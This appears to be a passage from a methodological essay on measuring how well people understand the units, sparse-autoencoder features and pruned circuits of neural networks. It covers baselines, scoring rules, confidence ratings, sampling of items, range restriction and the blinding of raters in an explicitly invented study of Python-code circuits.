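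Larger models were no easier to interpret. With natural reference photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With synthetic pictures, accuracy tended to fall as the models became better classifiers. The researchers had decided that a difference of ten percentage points between two models would matter in practice, and they concluded that there were no differences that mattered.

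They then made the task harder for two of the models by taking the new photographs from slightly less extreme points in each unit's activation range. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with natural photographs and was close to chance with synthetic pictures. Units that people found easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy. The 80% figure therefore measures how well people recognise what activates a unit most strongly, and is weak evidence of how well they understand its ordinary behaviour.

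This was the first large comparison of models by human performance, and it later served as the standard for an automated version of the task. It also assumed that 50% was the right baseline for every model.

### What people score when the pictures are uninformative

Julien Colin and three co-authors tested that assumption in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* on two of the nine models, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating reference pictures but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs show almost nothing about what a unit responds to, so people should have scored 50%.

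Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 participants), both significantly above chance. Colin's team attributes these results to elimination. If the weakly activating pictures show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the answer, even if the participant has no idea what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues could not have discovered this, because their condition without reference pictures removed the weakly activating pictures as well.

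Elimination is some evidence of understanding. Some units carry information at both ends of their range, like the string-closing circuit's neuron for the type of quotation mark, and someone who knows only the negative end still knows half of what the unit does. But elimination helped more with one model than with the other, which is a more serious problem for comparing them.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored higher, with 83% against 80%. The order reversed when Colin's team measured each model's score from its own baseline. The last column of the table adds a different correction, which divides the difference between a model's score and its baseline by the difference between a perfect score and that baseline.

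| Model | Original task | Uninformative references | Difference | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

The two models are practically tied under this second correction. It is suitable when people use the shortcut on some trials and need real understanding on the rest, because only those remaining trials can measure understanding. Subtraction doesn't account for a model with a high baseline having less room to improve. So the control experiment doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand. It does show that researchers can't rank models by raw accuracies that are a few points apart, and that they have to choose a correction before they see which one favours their hypothesis.

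It also weakens the earlier finding about size. The nine models had similar raw accuracy, but their baselines may have differed, and only two have been measured. If the shortcut was more useful for some models than for others, it could have hidden a real trend with size or created a false one.

### Pointing and naming

Colin's team replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong alternative to eliminate. They also replaced units with features from sparse autoencoders and chose features that mattered to the models' decisions on a shared set of images. For each feature, participants saw one synthetic picture, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in those photographs.

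In the pointing task, which measures what the team calls localizability, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. A program compared the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let *v* be the heatmap's value at the clicked spot and *p* the share of pixels with a value no higher than *v*. Let *p*_μ be the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score *s* is then

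*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *p*_μ, if *p* is below *p*_μ,

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ), otherwise.

A click on the peak scores 1, a click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and clicks in between are scored by rank. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel with a higher value than 95% of the picture. If the feature is diffuse and half the pixels are below the mean, the click scores 0.95. If the feature is concentrated in a small area and 90% of the pixels are below the mean, the click scores 0.75, because its rank is halfway between the mean and the peak.

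Random clicking does not generally earn 0.5 on this scale, although Colin's team calls it "chance-anchored". A random click is equally likely to have any rank, so its average score is 0.75 − 0.5 × *p*_μ, which depends on the feature and is 0.5 for the diffuse one but only 0.30 for the concentrated one. In this study the error probably understates the scores of the models that did best, since their features were more concentrated. However, people don't click at random, and someone who ignored the explanation and always clicked on the main object might do well. The earlier result of 63% for that kind of rule suggests that the pointing task needs its own control with uninformative explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

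In the naming task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin's team used CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in a common numerical space, to measure how similar each description was to the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. The team calls this similarity plausibility, and its chance level is about 0.19. A second program measured agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Scoring was therefore automated, and the team acknowledges that the grading model has biases, but six alternative grading models gave similar results.

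The team recruited about 440 people through Prolific and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed its checks. It compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use either on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or on images with text (CLIP and SigLIP). All four are about the size of ViT-B. The table gives the median scores for pointing, plausibility and agreement, and the reported confidence.

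| Model | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on all three performance measures. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same gap with the pointing task, but it isn't an independent replication because three of the same researchers wrote it. The gap between foundation models and the smaller ViT-S is less certain. CLIP and DINOv3 did almost as well as ViT-S on pointing, and did better when the team rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap. ViT-B still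 ranked first after the rescoring, and DINOv2 and SigLIP still ranked lowest.

The models' ability at three standard vision tasks did not significantly predict how well people understood them, and Colin's team concludes that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. For one task, dividing a picture into labelled regions, the correlations with the three human measures ranged from −0.54 to −0.77, which would be a considerable trade-off if it held in a larger sample.

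Two other properties did correlate with better understanding. Models whose features were active in small, confined areas did better, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99 across the three measures. So did models that group objects into broad categories much as people do. The first result makes sense because a confined area gives people something definite to look at. The method may also have contributed, since the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure how confined a feature was and to score the clicks.

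The study provides little evidence about the effect of model size because it compares only one pair of models that differ mainly in size, ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-B did better at pointing and agreement but no better at plausibility.

### Why felt understanding is a poor criterion

The researchers could have ranked DINOv2 as the most interpretable of the six models if they had only asked participants to rate their own understanding. It has the highest score in the confidence column, but it came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Participants readily named its features, but often wrongly. Colin's team points out that other researchers had treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

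This finding depends on one model, DINOv2. For the other five, confidence and pointing give nearly the same order, with only ViT-S and CLIP swapped, and the rank correlation is 0.9. Including DINOv2 lowers it to about 0.1. Nobody could have told from the ratings alone that confidence was badly wrong about this model. When a comparison includes only a few models, one such error can decide the result.

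Confidence is more useful for comparing answers within a model. In the study of nine models, participants also rated their confidence on each trial. With natural photographs, confident answers were right more often than unconfident ones for almost all the models, but with synthetic pictures this held for two models at most. People seem able to tell when they have understood familiar material. Circuit diagrams are unfamiliar to nearly everyone, so confidence ratings for circuits may be more like those for synthetic pictures.

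### When the raters need to be experts

Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better at the forced choice than lay people, but found no significant difference between 10 people who knew convolutional networks and 13 who did not (*p* = 0.44). With groups this small, a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. In the experiment with covered squares, the two first authors, who had designed the test, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

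In both tasks, people look for what a set of pictures has in common, which requires good eyesight and some patience but no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told their lay participants only that the pictures were the "favorite images" of a computer program. That explanation was enough, and these results justify using lay people wherever researchers can explain the task so simply.

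Explanations made of several parts are harder for lay people to judge. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* used crowd workers but notes that explanations of neurons are meant for people who build or analyse models, and that the complexity of their logical formulas limits who can take part. Circuits require even more expertise. To follow the string-closing circuit, a person must know what an attention head does and be able to read Python. A lay person's failure to follow it would show only that the diagram requires training. Since lay people would fail on almost every circuit, their results would also be of little use for identifying which circuits are clearer.

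The sensible judges for circuits are therefore people with enough training to read the diagrams but no knowledge of the particular models. Colleagues from the same project don't qualify, however skilled, because they may recognise a circuit and remember what it does.

### Published expert accounts as an answer key

Descriptions would be easier to grade if researchers could compare them with accounts experts had already published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and colleagues tried this on six published circuits. Their agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments and described what each component does. Another language model, GPT-5, took the place of human raters and matched these descriptions to the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers, but when Haklay and colleagues examined the disagreements,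 they found that the published account was sometimes wrong.

One attention head in the language model Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label comes from a study of one narrow task, so it might fit better there than in general text. Even so, a grader who used the label as the answer key would have marked down a more careful description. In another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, several heads did not consistently match their published descriptions.

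The other problem was that models could answer from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the well-known indirect-object circuit, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing that circuit. Human experts have read the same papers, so a rater who recognises a famous circuit can repeat the published account without understanding the diagram on the screen.

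The expert accounts were not arbitrary, though. Haklay and colleagues tested how well experts had grouped attention heads by function, using only the model's behaviour. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used the size of that change as the distance between two heads and scored each group's compactness from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. This suggests that the experts had found real structure in every circuit, though only barely in the weakest one.

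Published accounts of circuits can help researchers design questions and train raters. They are too unreliable to use as an answer key, because an error in the key looks the same as a misunderstanding by the rater. The model's own behaviour is a better key and, unlike published accounts, is available for every circuit.

### The rating and the prediction task in the invented study

The six raters in the invented study can read Python and know how transformers work, but they did not help build or prune the four models. For each circuit, a rater has ten minutes with a diagram of its nodes and edges. The diagram shows examples of code beside each node, some where the node's activation is high and some where it is low.

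The rater first gives a rating from 1 to 7, with a description for three of the points:

- 1: I cannot say what any part of this circuit does.
- 4: I can explain some of the parts, but not how they produce the answer.
- 7: I can explain every part and how together they produce the answer.

Raters score the circuit before they answer the questions, because a rater who has just struggled with the questions would be judging them as well as the circuit.

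The rater then has another ten minutes to answer twelve questions, each with two possible answers. In six of them, the rater sees a new piece of code and predicts which continuation the model prefers. Anyone who knows Python could answer most such questions by assuming that the model is right, so the researchers choose three pieces of code on which it is right and three on which it is wrong. For the circuit that counts brackets, code with a stray bracket in an earlier comment would be a good example of the second kind. In the other six questions, the rater judges whether freezing a named node at its average would change the circuit's choice on a given input. It would in three cases and would not in the other three. A rater who assumes that the model is always right and that no single node matters will therefore score exactly 50%.

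The pruned circuit may behave differently from the full model on some of the new code. A rater who read the diagram correctly would then get the answer wrong. The researchers therefore use only code on which the circuit and the full model agree, and record how much they discard for each model. If they discard far more for the large models than for the small ones, the large models' circuits are less faithful, and good predictions about those circuits are weaker evidence about the full models.

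A second group of people, with the same training, answers the same questions using uninformative diagrams. The researchers make these by rewiring the original diagrams' edges at random and replacing the examples beside the nodes with unrelated code, keeping the number of nodes and edges the same. The second group's accuracy gives a separate baseline for each of the four models, a precaution suggested by the forced choice. The main human criterion is the six raters' gain in accuracy over that baseline, divided by the largest gain possible. The rating is a secondary criterion, useful mainly for comparing circuits from the same model.

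At twenty minutes per circuit, each rater needs 40 hours, or about one working week, to judge all 120 circuits. A full analysis would take 120 days. Under the time limit, a circuit that people could master in a day but not in ten minutes will count as hard to understand, so the study measures what trained people can grasp quickly. Six raters each answer twelve questions per circuit, which gives 72 answers for each circuit and 2,160 for each model.

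## Choosing which circuits and features people see

In the invented study, the six raters give 2,160 answers about each model, all on the same 30 circuits. A different 30 from the same model could lead to a different result, however carefully the raters work. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing what people see, and that rule depends on the population, which is the full set of circuits, features or units that the claim is about.

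### The population behind the claim

People may find one set of features or neurons in a model much clearer than another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had people rate the interpretability of features and neurons from Pythia-70M, a small language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some features were sampled at random, and others came from circuits, so they strongly affected the model's output in a particular task. Random features averaged 52.8. Features from circuits for subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" after "the teacher" but "are" after "the teachers") averaged 62.3, and those from a circuit for telling professors from nurses averaged 81.5. Neurons from the agreement circuits averaged 30.2, compared with 32.6 for random neurons.

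Features therefore beat neurons by 20 points in the random samples and by 32 points in the samples from the agreement circuits. A random sample is needed to judge how clear a whole dictionary of features is. But someone who plans to trace circuits will mostly see features like those in the circuit samples, so a random sample would make that work look harder than it is.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with dead features, which almost never activate. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers inspected 30 random live features from each SAE. They treated a feature as dead if it stayed inactive across 100,000 inputs, and they left dead features out of the percentages they reported. If 24 of 30 live features are clear and half of the dictionary is dead, this method gives a figure of 80%, even though only 40% of the whole dictionary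 is clear. Leaving out dead features makes sense because they play no part in the model's behaviour, but their share can differ between models and depends on how long researchers wait for a feature to activate. Marks and colleagues counted a feature as alive if it activated in a batch of 512 tokens (words or word fragments). Only 12% to 20% of the features in their attention-layer SAEs did so, and some of the others may represent rare concepts.

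### Drawing units and features

The simplest rule gives every unit in a model the same chance of selection. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* instead selected 84 units per model, each by drawing a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so the simplest rule would have selected mostly late units.

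Drawing a layer first, then a unit within it, gives every layer equal weight, which can change a model's average. Suppose people answer correctly 90% of the time for the 100 units of an early layer and 70% of the time for the 900 units of a late one. The average over units is 72%, but the average over layers is 80%. Both are legitimate, but they describe different populations, and they could rank two models differently if one model has more of its units in late layers.

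The eligible layers should also be comparable across models. In most of the convolutional networks, the team drew from convolution layers, normalisation layers and the outputs of larger blocks. In GoogLeNet, they drew only from the last layers of each block, to match earlier experiments. This difference may have contributed to the finding that no newer model surpassed GoogLeNet.

With few raters, it is safer to choose features from every layer deliberately than to rely on chance to cover them all. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained two types of SAE at several sites in each of several layers of the language model Pythia-2.8B. Five raters each judged 30 features, one chosen at random from each SAE, for a total of 150. The five features from each SAE are enough to compare the two types across the whole model, but too few to show much about any one layer.

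Samples should also match on properties that could affect the ratings but are not under study. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compares three types of SAE. An SAE that uses more features per input may divide information among them differently, so the researchers chose SAEs of each type with close to 20, 75 or 150 active features on average. People rated the three types as similarly interpretable. Without the matching, differences in the number of active features could have created or hidden a difference in ratings between the types.

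Random samples from two models may also differ in subject matter, with many dog features in one and many textures in the other. Colin's team avoided this by choosing the images first. They took one image from each of 559 broad classes, used the same images for every model, and selected the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction on each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model.

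Some features mattered on many images, so there were fewer different features than trials. The number ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B, and the average feature appeared in about three trials for CLIP and 1.3 for ViT-B. This sample weights each feature by how often the model relies on it, so it suits claims about the features a user is likely to meet but not claims about the whole dictionary. For example, if the features that CLIP reuses most are broad and hard to interpret, each one will count against its score in several trials.

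### How many items and how many judgments of each

The researchers in the nine-model study based the number of units per model, 84, on a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. In a pilot, they and their lab colleagues did the task for two models. The models differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between units. The team needed 86 units per model to have a 95% chance of detecting such a difference at a strict significance level. They also wanted 30 answers per unit, which keeps the standard error for a single unit below 10 points. Each participant could answer 40 questions, so 86 units would have required 64.5 participants. They settled on 84 units and 63 participants.

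With a limited budget, researchers must choose between judging many items a few times each (breadth) and judging a few items many times (depth). In a pilot on this question, Colin's team collected judgments on 80 neurons from DINOv2, and the average score was 0.5555. They then simulated cheaper studies by resampling the data 200 times. The table shows the typical spread of each simulated study's results.

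| Simulated study | Spread |
|---|---|
| 10 units, all judgments | 0.029 |
| 30 units, all judgments | 0.014 |
| 60 units, all judgments | 0.006 |
| All units, one image judged once | 0.038 |
| All units, one image judged three times | 0.028 |
| All units, ten images judged once | 0.008 |

The team concluded that breadth (measuring more units) approaches the reference faster than depth (collecting more judgments per unit), so it designed the main study to cover as many features as possible. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to, because a subset containing all 80 units must match the reference exactly, so the spread shrinks partly by construction. The spreads for 10, 30 and 60 units are close to what drawing without replacement from 80 units would produce. In a population of thousands, the same variation between units would give a standard error of about 0.018 with 30 units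 and 0.013 with 60. Also, the simulation that measured 30 units thoroughly did better than the one that measured all 80 with three judgments each, which taken alone would be a reason to choose depth.

The team's other argument is stronger. The 80 neurons are themselves only a sample, and more judgments of the same neurons cannot correct for an unlucky draw. If researchers judge *n* units *k* times each, the variance of the model's average is

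*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*),

where *B* is the variance between units and *W* the variance between judgments of the same unit. A fixed budget fixes *nk*, and with it the second term, so only a larger *n* makes the average more precise. Suppose units have a standard deviation of 0.15 and single answers one of 0.4, and researchers can afford 300 answers. The standard error is 0.053 with 10 units, 0.036 with 30 units and 0.025 with 300 units judged once each.

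This calculation assumes that a question about a new unit takes no longer to answer than another question about an old one. That is false for circuits, because reading a new diagram takes much longer. The within-model correlation also requires a reasonably accurate value for each circuit, since noise in these values weakens it. Both points favour a compromise, such as the invented study's 30 circuits per model with 72 answers each. If circuits vary as much as the units in the vision pilot, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Using the same tasks in both models could reduce this error.

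### Inputs beyond the top activations

After choosing a feature, researchers have to choose the inputs on which people judge it. Many studies use only the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that a description fits. Suppose a neuron responds only to lizards and its description is "animal". The description fits all the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, but it also fits pictures of dogs, which don't activate it.

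Testing a description properly means checking it on inputs of all kinds, including those that leave the neuron inactive. The team estimates that having three raters label a whole image collection for one neuron and one description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheap but often useless. If one picture in a thousand shows a lizard, a random sample of 100 pictures will contain no lizard about 90% of the time.

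Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, which selects informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. A cheap image-and-text model, SigLIP, first guesses how likely each picture is to show the concept. The probability of selecting a picture is then roughly proportional to

|*a* × *c*|,

where *a* is the neuron's activation and *c* is SigLIP's guess, both measured from their averages in standard deviations. In the correction, a picture that was 50 times as likely to be selected as in a random draw counts for one fiftieth as much. The estimate therefore still describes the whole collection.

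*Beyond Top Activations*, a later version for CVPR 2026, calls the method model-guided importance sampling and reports that it cut the number of inputs needed about 13-fold. The earlier version reported a reduction of about 30-fold. Its crowd-worker trial used five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards, so the reduction might be smaller for neurons with vaguer concepts, where SigLIP's guesses are less useful. Selecting pictures by the neuron's squared activation alone also did much better than random selection. Researchers studying circuits could use this simpler rule, because they rarely have a model that can guess what a node represents with little compute.

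The choice of inputs also affects automatic scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports explanation scores, which measure how well a written description predicts when a feature is active. The scores were significantly lower on random text than on a mixture of random and top-activating text, but SAE features still scored better than the alternatives. The researchers caution that small random samples understate the scores, because most features are inactive on most text and the few strong activations carry much of the information.

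A practical compromise is to show people inputs from several levels of activation, as the raters saw for *Jumping Ahead*. For circuits, the examples should also include text from outside the task. Gao and colleagues checked whether the nodes of the string-closing circuit kept their meaning across all the training data, and found that only some did. A rater who saw only examples of strings would overestimate how clear the other nodes are.

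### Tasks, target loss and pruning runs

Every circuit belongs to a task, so the list of tasks largely determines the sample. A researcher who tries tasks on a model while writing them will tend to keep those that produce neat circuits. Choosing circuits for their apparent simplicity, as Gao and colleagues did for their three hand analyses, narrows the sample further. It is better to finish the list before any pruning and to base it on something outside the models, such as random places in ordinary Python files. All models should then get the same tasks. Otherwise, a difference between a small and a large model could be due to the tasks, for example if one was tested on closing strings and the other on tracking variable types.

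Some tasks will be too hard for the smallest model. If researchers give each model whatever tasks it can do, the larger models will have harder tasks, and their circuits may be harder to read for that reason alone. Comparing the models only on tasks they can all do is fairer, but it leaves out the abilities that only the larger models have. Researchers can report results on those tasks separately.

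Researchers have to test whether the full model can do a task before they prune it. The nonsense task in the Anthropic Fellows replication showed that a small model could fail a task and still yield a circuit that passes it.

The target loss should be the same for all models, because a circuit generally needs more edges to reach a lower loss. Suppose a small model has a loss of 0.10 on a task and a large one has a loss of 0.01. If each circuit had to come within 0.02 of its own full model's loss, the large model's circuit would have to reach 0.03 and the small model's only 0.12. The large model's circuit might be bigger just because it had to perform better. A common target of 0.15 avoids this but has a milder problem, which is that the large model's circuit can leave out whatever makes the full model so accurate. Counting edges at a second, stricter target would show whether this matters.

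Pruning results also depend on the random starting point, or seed. At the replication's failure rate of 23%, three runs would all fail about once in 80 attempts and five runs about once in 1,500, so five runs per task and model should nearly always produce at least one circuit.

Choosing at random which of the successful runs people see avoids two problems. Keeping the smallest circuit favours models whose runs vary more. Suppose that circuits for a task average 40 edges in both a small and a large model, with a standard deviation between runs of 4 edges in the small model and 12 in the large one. The smallest of five would average about 35 edges in the small model and 26 in the large one. Picking the tidiest diagram is worse, because it selects for what the raters are supposed to judge.

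### Circuits too large to read

Some circuits will have hundreds of edges, and researchers may want to trim them or leave them out. An incomplete circuit can still be instructive, but in a comparison of model sizes, trimming would remove more from the models with larger circuits, so raters would read a less complete account of those models. For a case study of subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues kept the circuit manageable by including only the 86 nodes with a fairly large effect. They openly report that its faithfulness was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 means it does no better than a model with every node frozen at its average.

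Leaving out unreadable circuits causes a larger bias. In the invented example below, each model has 30 circuits. The invented study's main human criterion is the gain, and each unreadable circuit counts as 0 because people learn nothing from it.

| Model | Readable circuits | Average gain, readable only | Average gain, all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Large | 18 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

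People understand much less of the large model than of the small one, but someone who drops the unreadable circuits will conclude that the large model is slightly easier to understand. Dropping them biases the comparison whenever they are more common in one model than in the other, and a study of model size is meant to test whether they are.

Raters should see the whole circuit, even when it is oversized, in a diagram they can zoom and search, and answer as well as they can. If the circuit is unreadable, they will guess, and their accuracy will be close to chance. Researchers shouldn't automatically give oversized circuits the lowest mark, because that assumes large circuits are hard to understand, which is the hypothesis under test. Some may be easy, for instance if they repeat one simple pattern many times.

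Colin's team excluded features that were active on more than 10% of the patches into which a vision transformer divides an image. This removed about 7 to 90 candidate features per model, too few to change much in dictionaries of thousands, but such a rule could easily remove a tenth of one model's features and half of another's. Exclusion rules should therefore apply equally to all models and never depend on how clear an item looks, and researchers should report how many items each rule removed from each model.

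### Samples that weaken or inflate a correlation

Even a random sample can mislead if researchers take it from the wrong part of the range. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on a system that finds medical texts for a query. A language model wrote a description of each feature (the paper's term is "neuron"), then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new passages. Bouchacourt and Brison used the accuracy of these predictions as the feature's interpretability score.

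The human check used 30 features drawn at random from the 60 with the highest scores. Five medical experts read the descriptions and judged whether each of 30 passages, half of which activated the feature in question, did so. Their combined answers were right for 27 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct answers.

This is good evidence that people can use the best descriptions, but it can't show that the score separates good features from bad ones, because nobody judged a feature with a low score. The experts might have done just as well with low-scoring features, which would make the score worthless without changing the published result. Drawing ten features from each third of the full range of scores would have tested the score with no more work for the experts.

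The selection also means that the experts' higher average correlation doesn't show they are better judges than the language model. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 on the same collection of texts in the study's main configuration, but that average covers a much wider set of features.

Selecting from a narrow range generally weakens the correlation between a score and a human criterion. The differences in score become small, while the scatter in people's judgments stays as large as before. Selecting only from the two ends has the opposite effect. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation *r* in the whole population becomes

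*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

in the sample, where *u* is the standard deviation of the scores in the sample divided by that in the population. The table applies this to a true correlation of 0.60 and scores with a bell-shaped distribution.

| Items in the sample | *u* | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Best-scoring tenth | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Middle half | 0.38 | 0.27 |
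| Top and bottom quarters | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| Top and bottom tenths | 1.80 | 0.80 |

The same score could appear nearly useless or excellent depending on which items people saw. Extreme groups are useful for an inexpensive first test, because a score that can't separate its best items from its worst is unlikely to separate the rest. But researchers shouldn't report the resulting correlation as if it held for the whole population. The slope of the line, such as how far ratings fall when the number of edges doubles, is also worth reporting because, under the same assumptions, it stays the same on average in all five samples.

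The range of models matters in the same way. If four models are almost the same size and have similar circuits, their average ratings will differ mostly by chance, and the between-model correlation will mean little.

### The sampling plan of the invented study

The imaginary researchers have four models, each four times as large as the one before. They want to make a claim about circuits for two-way choices in Python code that all four models can handle. They choose the circuits as follows.

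| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write tasks | Start from 200 random places in Python files that the models never saw | 120 tasks |
| Test ability | Every full model must reach a loss of 0.10 or less | 75 tasks |
| Prune | Five runs per task and model, to a loss of 0.15 | 1,500 runs |
| Check circuits | Every model needs at least one run that reaches the target and makes the same choice as the full model on 90% of new examples | 70 tasks |
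| Select tasks | Draw six tasks from each of five size groups | 30 tasks |
| Select circuits | Draw one successful run per task and model | 120 circuits |

A programmer who doesn't work on the models writes the tasks. Eighty of the 200 places either repeat an earlier task or offer no clear choice between two continuations.

To form the size groups, the researchers rank the 70 tasks within each model by the median number of edges over each task's successful runs. They average each task's four ranks and divide the tasks into five groups of 14, from the smallest circuits to the largest. Drawing equally from the groups keeps the mix of sizes close to that of all 70 tasks and avoids both a narrow range and a sample of extremes. The researchers set no upper limit on circuit size.

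Half of the examples beside each node are code from the task, and half are ordinary code. The researchers draw each half equally from four levels of activation, from the strongest to none. They train the raters on circuits from the 40 unused tasks, so that no rater practises on a task whose ratings count towards the results.

The researchers also publish the 45 tasks that failed the ability test, with the models that failed each one. The smallest model fails nearly all of them. For the models that can do these tasks, they report circuit sizes without human ratings, so their claim about understandability covers only tasks the smallest model can do. They report the five tasks lost at the circuit check in the same way, because if the largest model caused most of those losses, that would suggest its circuits are less faithful.

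## Keeping raters blind and measuring how far they agree

A rater who expects large models to be confusing may give a circuit a lower score after learning that it comes from the largest model. Blinding prevents this by hiding anything that could reveal which answer the hypothesis predicts. The diagram itself can reveal which model it comes from, so removing the model's name is not enough.

| What to hide | How a rater could find out | Precaution |
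|---|---|---|
| Score | An edge count in a caption or file name | Random codes for files, no counts on screen |
| Model and its size | A node called "layer 23, neuron 10,412", which a small model could not contain, or a diagram with one row per layer | Random letters for nodes, one row per step of the circuit |
| Training method | Many faint edges, or activations in an unusual range | The same drawing rules and a common activation scale for every model |
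| Hypothesis | The project's title, the recruitment notice or a colleague's remark | A neutral description of the job |
| Other raters' answers | A shared spreadsheet or a chat over lunch | Separate forms, no discussion until everyone has finished |

These precautions remove some information a trained reader could use, such as the real layer numbers, but keeping the nodes in their original order preserves most of what a reader needs to follow the circuit.

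Relabelling cannot disguise a circuit that a rater has already studied, such as the well-known indirect-object circuit. The invented study reduces this risk by taking its tasks from random places in Python files. Raters also report any circuit they recognise, and the researchers then drop that rater's answers on the task for all four models to keep the comparison balanced.

Blinding can also fail by accident. In the second part of the human study in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, seven raters judged 192 features from the language model Gemma-7B. They were not supposed to know a feature's layer, its site within the layer or the type of SAE it came from. Because of a software problem, they judged the features from attention layers separately, so they knew the site of those features. This probably did little harm, since the study compared two types of SAE and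 the raters still did not know which type each feature came from. The researchers disclosed the problem in a footnote.

### Order, separate roles and a closing question

Raters improve with practice and get worse when they are tired, so the order of the items can favour one model. Random order solves this when the items are unrelated, but in the invented study the same 30 tasks appear in all four models. A rater who has worked out how one model counts brackets will find the next bracket circuit easier.

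The researchers therefore divide the 120 circuits into four blocks of 30. Each block includes every task once, in random order. They also rotate the models so that, across the 180 combinations of six raters and 30 tasks, each model's circuit is the first the rater sees for that task 45 times, the second 45 times, and so on.

The people who prepare the circuits should not also judge them. The same people did both for OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits. In the invented study, one person prunes the models and draws the diagrams. Another replaces the names with codes, keeps the key and sends the diagrams out. The second person does not know what role circuit size plays in the study, and answers raters' questions in writing with a copy to all six, because a hint given to only one rater could shift that rater's answers.

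To check whether the blinding worked, each rater sees 40 of the diagrams again after the last circuit, ten from each model, and guesses which of the four models each came from. Random guessing would give about 60 correct answers out of 240 across all raters, and would give 72 or more less than 5% of the time if the guesses were independent. The raters also write down what they think the study was testing. These questions come last because asking them earlier would alert the raters to the comparison between models.

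Raters may make many correct guesses about model size even if nothing leaked. If larger models really are clearer and a rater already believes this, the rater will guess "large" for the clear circuits and often be right. Patients in a drug trial may likewise guess that they received the drug because they feel better. The researchers should therefore ask raters to explain each guess. "The node names looked odd" points to a leak, but "it was easy to follow" may not.

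### Raters can see how big a circuit is

Circuit size is especially hard to hide from raters because the score is the number of edges, and the diagram shows them. A rater who gives a 300-edge diagram a 2 may be confused by the circuit or may dislike the clutter. If clutter alone lowered the ratings, they would correlate with circuit size even if size had no effect on understanding. Size can also reveal which model a circuit came from, if one model's circuits are usually smaller than another's.

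Researchers cannot simply make all the diagrams the same size, because the study is meant to find out whether size really makes them harder to understand. They can try to separate the effect of size on understanding from its effect on raters' impressions, but no method does this completely.

Prediction tasks help most, because a rater's prejudice against large diagrams can directly lower the ratings they give but not the accuracy of their predictions. It can still lower accuracy indirectly if the rater gives up on a large diagram after a minute. Paying raters for correct answers makes this less likely, and recording the time they spend on each circuit makes it easier to detect.

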